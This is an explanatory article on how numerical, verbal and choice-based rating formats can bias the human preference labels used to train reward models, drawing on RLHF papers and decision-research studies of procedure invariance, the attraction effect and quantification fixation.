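# Numerical and Verbal Rating Formats and Their Effects on Human Preference Labels

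## What a rating format is and what it can change

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on people's judgments of what the assistants write. A rater reads one or more responses from a language model and records how good they are or which one is best. Each record is a preference label. The rating format is how the rater sees the responses and answers, for example with a number from 1 to 7, a phrase such as "slightly better", or a click on the preferred response. Raters sometimes judge the same responses differently when the format changes. Any consistent effect of the format on the labels can end up in the model trained on them, where it looks like something people wanted.

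### From label to reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the process, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, six from four responses and thirty-six from nine, and used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce responses with higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses instead of human raters.

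To learn from pairs, a reward model needs a rule that ties its numbers to people's choices. The most common rule, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is still the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden value *r* and makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two values:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

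If response A has a value of 2 and response B a value of 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that a person picks A is about 73%. The chance is 50% when the values are equal and about 95% when A's value is higher by 3. Adding ten to both values doesn't change the chance, so a model fitted this way learns how much better one response is than another, but not whether either is good.

Training applies the formula in reverse, inferring the difference in reward from the raters' choices. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A. The best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. If a different question format led 13 of those raters to choose B instead, only 60 would choose A, and the fitted difference would drop to 0.41. In this invented example, changing the question makes the reward model put the same two responses less than half as far apart.

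The formula also assumes that a rater's choice between two options is unaffected by any other options the rater has seen. This is doubtful for people, since adding an inferior option can raise the share of choices that go to the option it resembles (the attraction effect). *RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports that human preferences for text also violate this assumption.

Some reward models learn from scores instead. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) calls these regression models. They are trained to predict a rater's score by reducing the squared error between the prediction and the score, so the numerical distance between a 3 and a 4 directly affects what the model learns. Developers can also turn scores into pairs. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, UltraFeedback's developers paired the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring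 one. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted score differences into preferences and got comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people who score responses individually are not thinking about how the responses rank.

### Three choices that look like one

The designer of a labelling task must make three choices that are easy to confuse: how the items are presented, how the rater responds, and how many items the rater sees at once.

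Option format is how the items appear to the rater, whether as numbers, words, graphs, pictures, text or audio. For example, a phone's battery life can appear as "11 hours", as "good" or as a bar on a chart. Answer format is how the rater replies, whether with a numeric score, a verbal grade or a choice. Whether the rater judges each item alone or several side by side is separate from both formats and also matters.

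*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews an experiment that isolates the effect of seeing options together or separately. Participants imagined hiring a programmer for a special computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Everybody answered in the same format, by naming a salary. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced programmer offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700. Hsee and colleagues favour the explanation that "70 programs" is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas anyone can tell that 4.9 out of 5 is high.

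In AI labelling, raters usually score one response at a time, but a comparison requires at least two. A team that switches from scores to comparisons therefore usually changes both the answer format and the number of responses raters see at once, and if its labels shift, it cannot tell which change was responsible. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters saw both responses to a prompt throughout. They scored each one on a five-point scale and then said which was better, so the answer format changed while the responses in view stayed the same. They always scored first, however, so the scores may have influenced the comparisons. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and side-by-side judgement as a continuum, since a person who judges items one after another remembers the earlier ones.

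### One judgment, three answers

Suppose a rater compares two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Response A is "Ten minutes from when the water boils, then put it in cold water so it peels easily." Response B is "About ten minutes." The rater thinks both are correct but slightly prefers A for its tip about peeling.

| Answer format | What the rater enters | What remains for training |
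|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 7 for each response | A: 6, B: 5 | Two values, and the order A over B |
| Verbal grade | "A is slightly better" | The order, and a strength once someone has turned the words into a number |
| Plain choice | A | The order |

All three answers agree, but they can go wrong in different cases. Scores can miss a small preference. If the rater thinks of both responses as sixes, the scores don't show that the rater prefers A. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters comparing pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of them.

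The verbal grade preserves a small preference, but someone must then assign it a number. Wang and colleagues coded "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, with the sign showing which response won. In one of their training methods, that number multiplies the pair's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. A "much better" pair therefore counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, although the raters never said that one preference was three times as strong as the other.

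A plain choice between two responses doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one, and many projects that collect this information discard it. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale running from one response to the other, and the team reduced their answers to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

Designers of a rating format also decide whether to allow ties. A five-point comparison scale has a midpoint, while an eight-point scale makes the rater favor one response. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option so that raters would have to state a preference. This did not settle every comparison between responses that people value almost equally. On 22% of the samples, the raters disagreed and their average grade rounded to zero, and the team excluded those samples from training.

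In the egg example, "6 and 5" differs from "slightly better" both in using digits and in grading each response separately, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of using numbers instead of words. Lambert points out that a comparison scale usually records a single integer too, so digits are not what distinguishes a score from a comparison. A fair test of digits against words would keep everything else the same, for instance by letting one group rate each response with a number such as 5 and another group with a word such as "good".

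### Procedure invariance

In decision research, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should yield the same order of preference is called procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) use the term in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, and compare the principle to measuring weight. We expect the same object to be heavier whether we put two objects on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each separately and compare the readings. In the egg example, a rater who chose A but gave B the higher score would violate procedure invariance.

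In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic pairs procedure invariance with description invariance, the principle that the order of preference should not depend on the description of the options. Description invariance concerns option format, and procedure invariance concerns the way of asking, which includes answer format.

People violate both. Slovic's main example is a pair of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. The first bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between the bets, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had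 just chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. Economists who tried to eliminate such reversals mostly failed, though the reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Labelling work has plenty of repetition, but a rater seldom judges the same response twice, so an inconsistency would rarely be noticed or penalized.

Procedure invariance requires only that the order of preferences stay the same across formats. A format that leads people to use more of the scale can widen the gap between A and B from one point to three without violating it. A reward model trained by regression on those ratings would still learn the wider gap.

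### What counts as a format artefact

A format artefact is a systematic difference in labels that comes from the rating format rather than the responses. It can be a reversal in the order of responses or a stretched gap between them. Researchers can detect one by having comparable groups of raters judge the same responses using different formats, then checking whether the labels shift in a consistent direction. Several other problems can make labels look odd, and they need different remedies.

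Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored an identical exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The scale was the same each time, so the format cannot explain the differences. They chose this case from repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such differences are. Random error of this sort has no direction and should average out with enough raters, but it may not do so fully on a scale with a minimum and maximum. In a second dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more lenient. The difference may instead arise because someone who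 scatters answers between 0 and 100 will average somewhere near the middle, which is a lenient rating for a prompt that most people find very harmful.

Real disagreement between raters persists when the rating format changes. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, and some of the rest is surely taste, since one person may want a short answer about eggs and another may want one that includes a tip. The format can also make raters seem to disagree when they don't. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of ones and fives each rater gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Two raters with such different habits could rank every item identically and still give different scores.

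The effect of a rating format is most easily confused with people's liking for certain features of the responses, because researchers call that liking "format bias". In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and 39% of the winners contained a list, compared with 32% of the losers. Longer responses with lists may also have been better in other ways, so these figures do not prove that the lists won the votes. Even if they did, people would be reacting to the responses, and that reaction could affect scores as easily as choices. A developer may well want to remove this bias, but changing the rating scale is not the obvious way to do it.

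Rating format and response formatting can still interact. If one labelling tool displays bold type and another prints the raw asterisks, the option format has changed but the response has not. If raters favour lists more strongly when they choose between responses than when they score them, the extra preference is an artefact of the rating format, added to a real liking for lists. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar effect in UltraFeedback, where the language model GPT-4 did the labelling. The preference for such features was weaker there, perhaps because GPT-4 scored qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately before the scores were combined. This remains a guess, because the prompts and responses also differed from those in the other datasets.

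### Two bodies of evidence

Experiments on numbers, words and pictures mostly vary the option format, meaning how the options are presented. A participant sees a product's quality as "8 out of 10" or as "very good", but picks a product in either case. Labelling projects mostly vary how raters answer. Raters always judge a piece of text, but depending on the project they may give a score on a five-point scale, choose one of seven verbal grades, or click a thumbs-up button.

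A finding about how a product's quality is displayed does not necessarily hold for answer scales, or vice versa. A different display changes the information a person has to work with, and digits may make two products easier to compare. A different answer scale changes what the person must do with the same information. The casino bets are closer to labelling because the question changed while the options stayed the same. However, a bet consists only of chances and amounts, and its price is in the same currency as its payoffs, whereas an answer about boiling eggs contains no such numbers.

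There is less direct evidence on the answer side. Lambert writes that the effects of subtle interface changes on users are "not well-studied", and that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is one of the few attempts to trace a change in the question through to the learned reward, though it studies behaviour in simulated tasks rather than chat responses. When the question steered people towards how much the expected outcome had improved, the reward function learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the one learned from a control group. Steering them towards regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, brought no consistent improvement.

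## Added inferior options and the difference numbers make

Suppose a shop sells two laptops and rates each out of ten for speed and battery life. Laptop A gets 8 for speed and 5 for battery, laptop B gets 5 and 8, and customers split evenly between them. The shop then adds laptop D, with 7 for speed and 5 for battery. D is clearly worse than A, which is faster and lasts as long, but it is harder to compare with B, which is slower and has a better battery. Hardly anyone buys D, but in many experiments with ratings like these, adding it leads more people to buy A. This is called the attraction effect, and A is the target, B the competitor and D the decoy.

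The effect is relevant to rating formats because it seems to depend on how the options are presented. It is often strong when people read ratings in a table, but several research teams have not found it when people look at photographs or read descriptions. People in these studies always answer by choosing, so the evidence concerns only the format of the options.

### Why the effect breaks a rule of rational choice

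A customer who judges each laptop on its own merits, and who preferred B to A yesterday, might switch to D when it arrives. She has no reason to switch to A. Across many such customers, a new option can take buyers away from A but can't bring A any new ones. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, write this rule, called regularity, as an inequality. In the laptop example it reads:

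$$P(A \mid \{A, B, D\}) \le P(A \mid \{A, B\})$$

A stricter rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, also requires the ratio of A's buyers to B's to stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this rule. Psychologists had found violations of it by the 1970s, but they knew of no violations of regularity until 1982, when Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect.

### Counting target choices

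Researchers often measure the effect with the relative share of the target, or RST:

$$RST = \frac{n_{\text{target}}}{n_{\text{target}} + n_{\text{competitor}}}$$

If 57 of 100 people choose the target, 38 the competitor and 5 the decoy, the RST is 57/95, or 0.6. In this example, 1.5 times as many people choose the target as the competitor. An RST above 0.5 indicates an attraction effect, and one below 0.5 indicates a repulsion effect, in which the decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles.

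The 0.5 benchmark works only if each option is the target equally often. Suppose 70% of people prefer laptop B to laptop A, with or without a decoy. If the decoy always resembles B, the RST will be about 0.7 even though the decoy has no effect. If it resembles B half the time and A the other half, the target's share will be 0.7 in one half and 0.3 in the other, which averages 0.5.

An experiment in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021) shows how a one-sided design can mislead. Participants, most of them students, each made a single choice among lotteries and were paid their winnings. The decoy always resembled the safer lottery. With the decoy present, 54% chose the safer lottery and 45% the riskier one, an RST of about 0.55. In a separate group that saw no decoy, 66% chose the safer lottery. Its share was therefore lower with the decoy, though with fewer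 than 80 people in each group the difference could be chance. The lotteries listed every prize and probability as a number, so numbers don't guarantee an attraction effect.

An RST above 0.5 also doesn't prove that choices violated regularity. Suppose two options split the choices evenly, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 48% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy. The RST is then 0.53, even though the target's share has fallen from 50% to 48%. Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity. The studies below also used different measures. The sceptics mostly tested whether the target's share of all choices rose, while the largest recent experiment used the RST, which can exceed its benchmark more easily.

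### The 2014 dispute

By 2014 researchers had published dozens of demonstrations of the effect. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) observed in *The Limits of Attraction* that in nearly all of them, participants saw two or three products described by two numbers each. People buying a television usually look at the screens in the shop rather than choose between "7.3, $390" and "8.8, $610".

Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people judged at least one attribute by seeing, tasting or recognizing it instead of reading a number. Some participants tasted two flavours of Kool-Aid, sometimes with a watered-down version of one as the decoy. Others chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange, or between the films *Speed* and *Grease*, with or without *Grease 2*. None of the 19 studies produced a significant attraction effect. The only significant change was a repulsion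 effect, in which Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52% of choices when the alternatives included a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water.

Some of the other drops in the target's share are weaker evidence against the effect than they look, because a decoy that some people choose will usually take a few of them from the target. In the hotel study, the target's share fell from 70% to 67%, but 13% of people chose the decoy. Excluding them, as the RST does, raises the target's share to 77%. When all 19 results are recalculated this way, the target's share still falls in about a dozen, so most of the results don't show the effect under either measure.

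These studies include no numeric version for comparison, and people may have such firm tastes in fruit that they would ignore a decoy in any format. Frederick and colleagues therefore ran further studies that offered the same kind of choice in different formats. In two of them, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with the chance of winning shown as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people chose between televisions, with picture quality shown as either a rating or a sample photograph. Two more studies, which used frozen orange juice, come closest to comparing numbers with words. The table gives the target's share of choices in each version.

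| Options | What people saw | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Percentage chance | 14% | 28% |
| | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Percentage chance | 21% | 37% |
| | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Quality rating out of ten | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Quality rating out of 100 | 26% | 56% |
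| | Rating and description | 14% | 26% |
| | Description only | 26% | 22% |

The gambles are the cleanest comparison, because a wheel with 28% of its area shaded carries the same information as "28%". Frederick and colleagues asked people to estimate the chances from the wheels, and the average answers were 71% for the safe gamble (actually 73%) and 28% for the risky one (actually 28%). The percentages produced a clear attraction effect in both studies, but the wheels produced none.

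The television result is less certain. When the team repeated the study with about 4,000 people browsing the web, the target's share in the numeric version fell from 29% to 28%, and 16% chose the decoy. The team found an attraction effect only after assuming that everyone who chose the decoy had clicked at random, and that just as many people had clicked at random on each of the other televisions.

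The orange juice studies took their descriptions from a 1987 experiment. For instance, the description of a juice rated 50 out of 100 was "Medium fresh-orange character mingled with faint processed-orange taste". The effect vanished when people saw only the descriptions. But the description-only group took part in a later study, so the comparison between numbers and words wasn't randomized. The descriptions also didn't match the ratings they replaced. When Frederick and colleagues asked people to turn the three descriptions into scores out of 100, only 10% gave answers within ten points of all three original ratings. The effect may therefore have weakened because a description made the decoy seem better or worse than its number did, rather than because the information was verbal.

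Across the whole project, the effect appeared in four of five comparisons where people saw only numbers, in two of five where numbers came with a picture or description, and in none of the 27 studies where at least one attribute had no number.

Yang and Lynn (2014) independently reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results, significantly fewer than expected from studies of that size if the effect were general. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect substantially smaller. In one scenario, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a lesser-known cola or lemon-lime drink as the decoy.

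### Replies and new failures

Earlier researchers had reported the effect with options presented without numbers, and Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce those results either. In a 1998 study by Sen, a decoy raised the share of people choosing a restaurant described in words from 38% to 61%. In the repeat, with about 200 online workers, the share rose from 47% to 49%. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) reported the effect when people judged which of several rectangles was largest. That effect was small, about two percentage points on the trials where it was clearest, and detecting it took 49 students making 720 judgments each. Frederick and colleagues asked 179 people to make 40 judgments each, with a somewhat different set of rectangles, and the target's share fell from 47% to 42%. Because this repeat had fewer trials and altered shapes, it is weak evidence against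 such a small effect.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research* and, according to Rath and colleagues' summary, listed conditions that can suppress the effect. People may already strongly prefer one of the two main options, fail to notice that the target beats the decoy, differ in how much they care about each attribute, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. Simonson, who had run two of the experiments that Frederick and colleagues couldn't reproduce, also published a reply and called the replications misguided in its title.

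The list of conditions could reasonably explain the fruit and Kool-Aid results, since someone who dislikes oranges won't choose one just because a mouldy orange is lying next to it. The list explains the gamble results less well. Without a decoy, people split more evenly between the gambles when they saw wheels than when they saw percentages, so strong prior preferences should have been less of an obstacle with the wheels. People also noticed that the decoy was inferior, since only one of the 324 who saw it with the wheels chose it. People also split almost evenly, 53% to 47%, between the televisions shown in photographs, and the decoy still didn't make them more likely to choose the target.

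In a 2021 study designed to meet all of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett asked people to choose among films identified by title. According to Rath and colleagues, the effect was precisely zero. Trendl and colleagues concluded that it may be limited to the artificial options that researchers build for experiments. A film title reminds people of things the experimenter never lists, such as the plot, the actors and whether they enjoyed their last viewing. In this respect, a film resembles a chatbot response more than a table of laptop ratings does.

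Other experiments have found the effect without printed numbers. Cataldo and Cohen found it in 2019 with bar graphs. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments with scatterplots, two of which gave good evidence for the effect while the third was inconclusive. Bars and dots on a plot are visual, but they represent quantities that a viewer can read off. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also distinguishes quantitative visual attributes from qualitative ones. The effect may depend on whether the attributes are quantitative rather than on whether they are printed as digits.

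### Tables against bar graphs

The largest direct test of presentation is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In a registered report, reviewers approve the design and analysis plan before the researchers collect data, so the journal can't reject the study because its results are uninteresting. This helps in a field where both sides suspect that unwelcome results go unpublished.

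The team recruited 2,293 people online. Of these, 1,996 chose among three options and the rest chose between two. The options came from six kinds of goods. Paper towels, highlighters and walking shoes came from a 2014 study by Noguchi and Stewart that had found strong effects, and the team wrote new ratings for apartments, cars and laptops. Hasan and colleagues varied three things:

- whether the ratings appeared as numbers in a table or as bars in a graph
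- whether each option had its own row, which makes it easy to compare options on one attribute, or its own column, which should encourage people to consider each option as a whole
- the order of the target, competitor and decoy, with all six possible orders

These variations combine into 24 conditions. Each person made twelve choices, six from tables and six from graphs, and answered ten questions about US state capitals in between. The decoy could resemble either main option, so an RST of 0.5 was a fair benchmark. The team planned for about 900 choices in each condition, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a true RST of 0.58.

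The RST was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of the 24 conditions, and it averaged about 0.6. In the remaining condition, a graph in which the competitor stood between the target and the decoy, it was 0.544, which is also above 0.5 but not significant at the strict threshold the team had set to account for running 24 tests.

Graphs weakened the effect overall. The effect was strongest when people saw the decoy first, then the target, then the competitor, and weakest when the competitor came between the decoy and the target. Layout made no difference on average, which contradicts Cataldo and Cohen (2019), who found the effect in only one of the two layouts.

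The choice of goods may matter as much as the format. The older goods produced significant effects in 20 of 24 conditions, and the new ones in only 11. A larger sample can't explain this gap, because the results for the older group were based on fewer choices. That group contained only paper towels and highlighters, since the team had copied one rating for the shoes incorrectly and left them out of both groups. A more likely reason is that Hasan and colleagues picked goods that had already shown strong effects, with RSTs of 0.80 for highlighters and 0.82 for paper towels in the original study. Products chosen for an unusually large effect will tend to show a larger one than products chosen without regard to effect size.

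In an exploratory (unplanned) analysis, the difference between tables and graphs held for the two older goods, both everyday products, but not for the new ones (apartments, cars and laptops). The general claim that numbers strengthen the attraction effect therefore has support only from the two everyday products.

The design may also have made graphs and tables look more alike than they are. Each person saw the same sets of options in both formats, so half of the participants had already chosen from the tables when they reached the graphs. The state capitals were meant to interrupt their memory, but some people may still have repeated an earlier choice.

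These results count against the strongest version of the 2014 claim, that the effect needs printed numbers. Hasan and colleagues tested no photographs or verbal descriptions, so the results don't overturn the findings on those formats. A bar graph still displays an exact value for each attribute, and anyone can see which bar is taller. Hasan and colleagues note that a photograph of fruit differs because the viewer has to decide which attributes matter and judge how good each one is.

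### How numbers could strengthen the effect

One explanation is that numbers make it easy to see that the target beats the decoy. A glance at the laptop table shows that A has the same battery life as D and is faster. Comparing two photographs of hotel rooms takes more judgment, and people may disagree about which room is nicer.

Rath and colleagues turn this idea into a count of wins. A person compares the options two at a time and gives the target (A) or the competitor (B) a point for each clear win. A and B tie, and A gets a point for clearly beating the decoy (D). The decoy therefore puts A ahead only if the person can't tell whether B is better than D. If B also clearly beats D, B gets a point too, and A and B are level.

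They tested this with shapes instead of numbers. They designed star-shaped figures so that people would easily see that the target was better than the decoy but have more trouble ranking the competitor against it. Three stars arranged in a triangle produced an attraction effect. Rectangles, for which the two comparisons differed less in difficulty, produced none on average. The effect of order in Hasan and colleagues' experiment also fits this account, since people can compare the target and decoy more easily when they are side by side. So does the shopping experiment in *Influence of Visual Coding Based on Attraction Effect on Human–Computer Interface* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where displaying the target and decoy in a matching visual style, especially the same colour, strengthened the attraction effect.

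The gamble results are a problem for this explanation. In the second gamble study, the target and the decoy had identical wheels, with prizes of $33 and $30 printed as numbers. The target's advantage could hardly have been more obvious, but the decoy still had no effect. People may need to see that the target is better than the decoy for the decoy to work, but evidently that isn't enough.

Frederick and colleagues also discuss Simonson and Tversky's 1992 proposal that a decoy can make the target look like a bargain by offering a worse trade-off. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and a third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 when moving from the first car to the second, but $7,000 when moving from the second to the third. The third car makes the second look better, but only to someone who has numbers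 to divide. This can't be the full explanation either. In the second gamble study, the decoy had the same chance of winning as the target and a smaller prize, so there was no exchange rate to work out, but the percentages still produced a strong effect. The decoy may also change how much weight people give to each attribute, for instance by making a difference in price seem small.

A leading mathematical account is the Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator, or MLBA. In this model, support for each option builds up over time through comparisons with the other options, and comparisons between similar values count for more. A simplified calculation with the laptops shows how this favours the target. If we add up the differences on both attributes, A and B are level with each other, and each beats D by one point:

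- A against D: 1 point faster, same battery, for a total of +1
- B against D: 2 points slower, 3 points more battery, for a total of +1

If every difference counts equally, the decoy, D, helps A and B by the same amount. If differences of a single point count double because the values are so close, A's advantage over D becomes 2 while B's stays at 1, so A is favored over B.

The MLBA makes no predictions about format because it starts from the values themselves, so an 8 in a table and a bar eight units high are the same input. Hasan and colleagues explain that no current model of this kind describes how people get from what is on the page to the values they compare. Modellers could add such a step, for example by giving more weight to adjacent options, which would account for the effect of order.

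Graphs could also let people compare attributes. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood found in 2024 that when two attributes share a scale, people compare them with each other, and the attraction effect weakens. Bars make this easy, since people can see that a laptop's speed bar is taller than its battery bar. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this is why graphs weakened the effect. It might also explain why format made no difference for the new goods. Their attributes were on a common ten-point scale even in the tables, so people could already compare speed with battery life without a graph. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

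### Labelling with two responses or more

Many labelling tasks show a rater only two responses, so there is no decoy and the attraction effect can't arise within the task. It could arise when raters see larger sets, such as those OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT. Responses to one prompt often resemble each other, and a set may well include a good answer and a slightly worse version of it.

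Raters might be evenly split between the two answers about boiling an egg, one with a tip about peeling and one that just gives the time. Then they see a third answer that repeats the first answer and its tip but muddles the explanation. If the effect were as strong here as the average in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, raters would now choose the answer with the clear tip over the one that just gives the time 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices would put the two answers 0.41 apart, when the difference should be zero.

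An effect that large is unlikely for ordinary text. A response about eggs doesn't come with ratings for clarity or completeness, so the rater has to form an impression by reading. The closest experiments used restaurant descriptions, juice descriptions and film titles, and in the most recent studies of each, the decoy had no detectable effect. A muddled version of a good answer might even make the good one look worse by association. When Frederick and colleagues added diluted grape Kool-Aid to the choices, the share choosing ordinary grape fell from 53% to 39%, a result just short of statistical significance.

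Raters who score several responses before choosing among them produce their own numbers, which might bring the effect back, but the evidence is mixed. When people rated the picture quality of the televisions before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. When they first estimated the chances for the gambles or scored the juice descriptions, the decoy made no difference. A labelling tool that prints scores for accuracy, clarity and tone beside each response would more closely resemble the tables in which the effect is strongest.

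When raters read responses one after another, they must remember the earlier ones. Evans and colleagues tested sequential presentation in 2021 with simple visual judgments. The decoy strongly reduced choices of the target when people saw the target first, the decoy second and the competitor last. When the three appeared together on one screen, in the same order from left to right, the decoy increased choices of the target. Long responses are more like the sequential case, because raters can't take in three of them at a glance even when they share a screen.

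A developer could test for this effect by showing raters three responses, with scores for one group and without them for another. The third response should be flawed and should resemble each of the main two equally often. Some raters should see only the main two.

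## How format shifts the weight given to each feature

A rating format can reverse a preference without adding a third option, by changing how much each feature counts. Suppose a rater would score two responses, P and Q, on accuracy and detail as follows.

| Response | Accuracy | Detail | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
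| Q | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Q wins if accuracy and detail count equally, and P wins if accuracy carries 70% of the weight. The responses and their scores are the same in both cases. If *w* is the weight on accuracy and the rest goes to detail, P's lead over Q is:

$$3w - 4(1 - w) = 7w - 4$$

P therefore scores higher whenever *w* exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). A rater who starts from equal weights needs to give accuracy only slightly more weight to switch to P, and a reward model trained on the new verdict would learn to give accuracy more weight. Few raters do this calculation, but the weights describe how strongly each feature affects the verdict.

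Psychologists have described several ways that format changes the weight people give each feature. Quantification fixation comes from how the options appear. Scale compatibility and the prominence effect come mainly from how the person answers. Evaluability depends on whether the person sees the options together or one at a time.

### Features that come with numbers

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, gave people choices between two options, each better on one feature. One feature appeared as a number and the other as words, stars or a bar. People shifted towards the option that was better on the numbered feature, which the team called quantification fixation. This effect appeared in 20 of their 21 experiments, which had more than 23,000 participants in total. The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation and ruled it out.

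One of these experiments had four versions, including some in which both features had the same format. Two thousand people recruited online imagined promoting one of two software engineers. Engineer A had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company. For engineer B, the figures were 80% and 90%. Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely" in place of some or all of the numbers. They were told what percentage each phrase stood for, such as 95% for "almost certain". About 500 people saw each version.

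| Likelihood of advancing | Likelihood of staying | Share choosing engineer A |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Words | 32.7% |
| Number | Number | 27.9% |
| Number | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Number | 21.8% |

The small gap between the all-words and all-numbers versions could be due to chance, but moving the number from one feature to the other changed A's share by 22 percentage points. The effect here therefore comes from giving only one feature a number. This result suggests that more raters would pick P if a screen showed "accuracy 8/10" beside a bar for detail, and that swapping the two displays would help Q.

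The shift can cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired one of two online workers and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw both candidates' scores in a maths game and a game about angles. The maths scores predicted trivia performance better. When the maths scores appeared as numbers and the angles scores as bars, 66.5% of participants hired the candidate who did better in the maths game, compared with 54.5% when the formats were swapped. Participants who saw the maths scores as bars earned 6% less.

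In a choice between restaurants, Chang and colleagues found no sign that people take a number as a hint that the feature is important. When cost appeared as a number, 72.4% of people said it mattered more than travel time, compared with 76.4% when travel time appeared as a number. Memory also explains little of the effect of numbers on choices. In a hotel experiment, people correctly recalled 93.3% of the values shown as numbers and 91.7% of the others, and this difference did not account for their choices.

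The team's explanation is that numbers are easier to compare, which they call comparison fluency. They tested it with two proposals for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Participants saw scores for one of these qualities as numbers and for the other as a bar graph. When the numbers were 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park if benefit was shown in numbers, and 75.0% did so if efficiency was. Other participants saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92. Of these, 72.7% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was shown in numbers, and 78.4% did so when efficiency was. Awkward fractions therefore removed the advantage of numbers and may have given the bar graph an advantage instead.

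In a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults, numbers swayed choices more among people who said they were comfortable with them, while actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. Chang and colleagues don't yet know whether numbers sway choices because they are easier to compare or because they only feel easier.

The effect also appeared when people saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. This result fits the explanation less well because they had no second hotel to compare it with, though they may have compared its price and rating with those of hotels in general.

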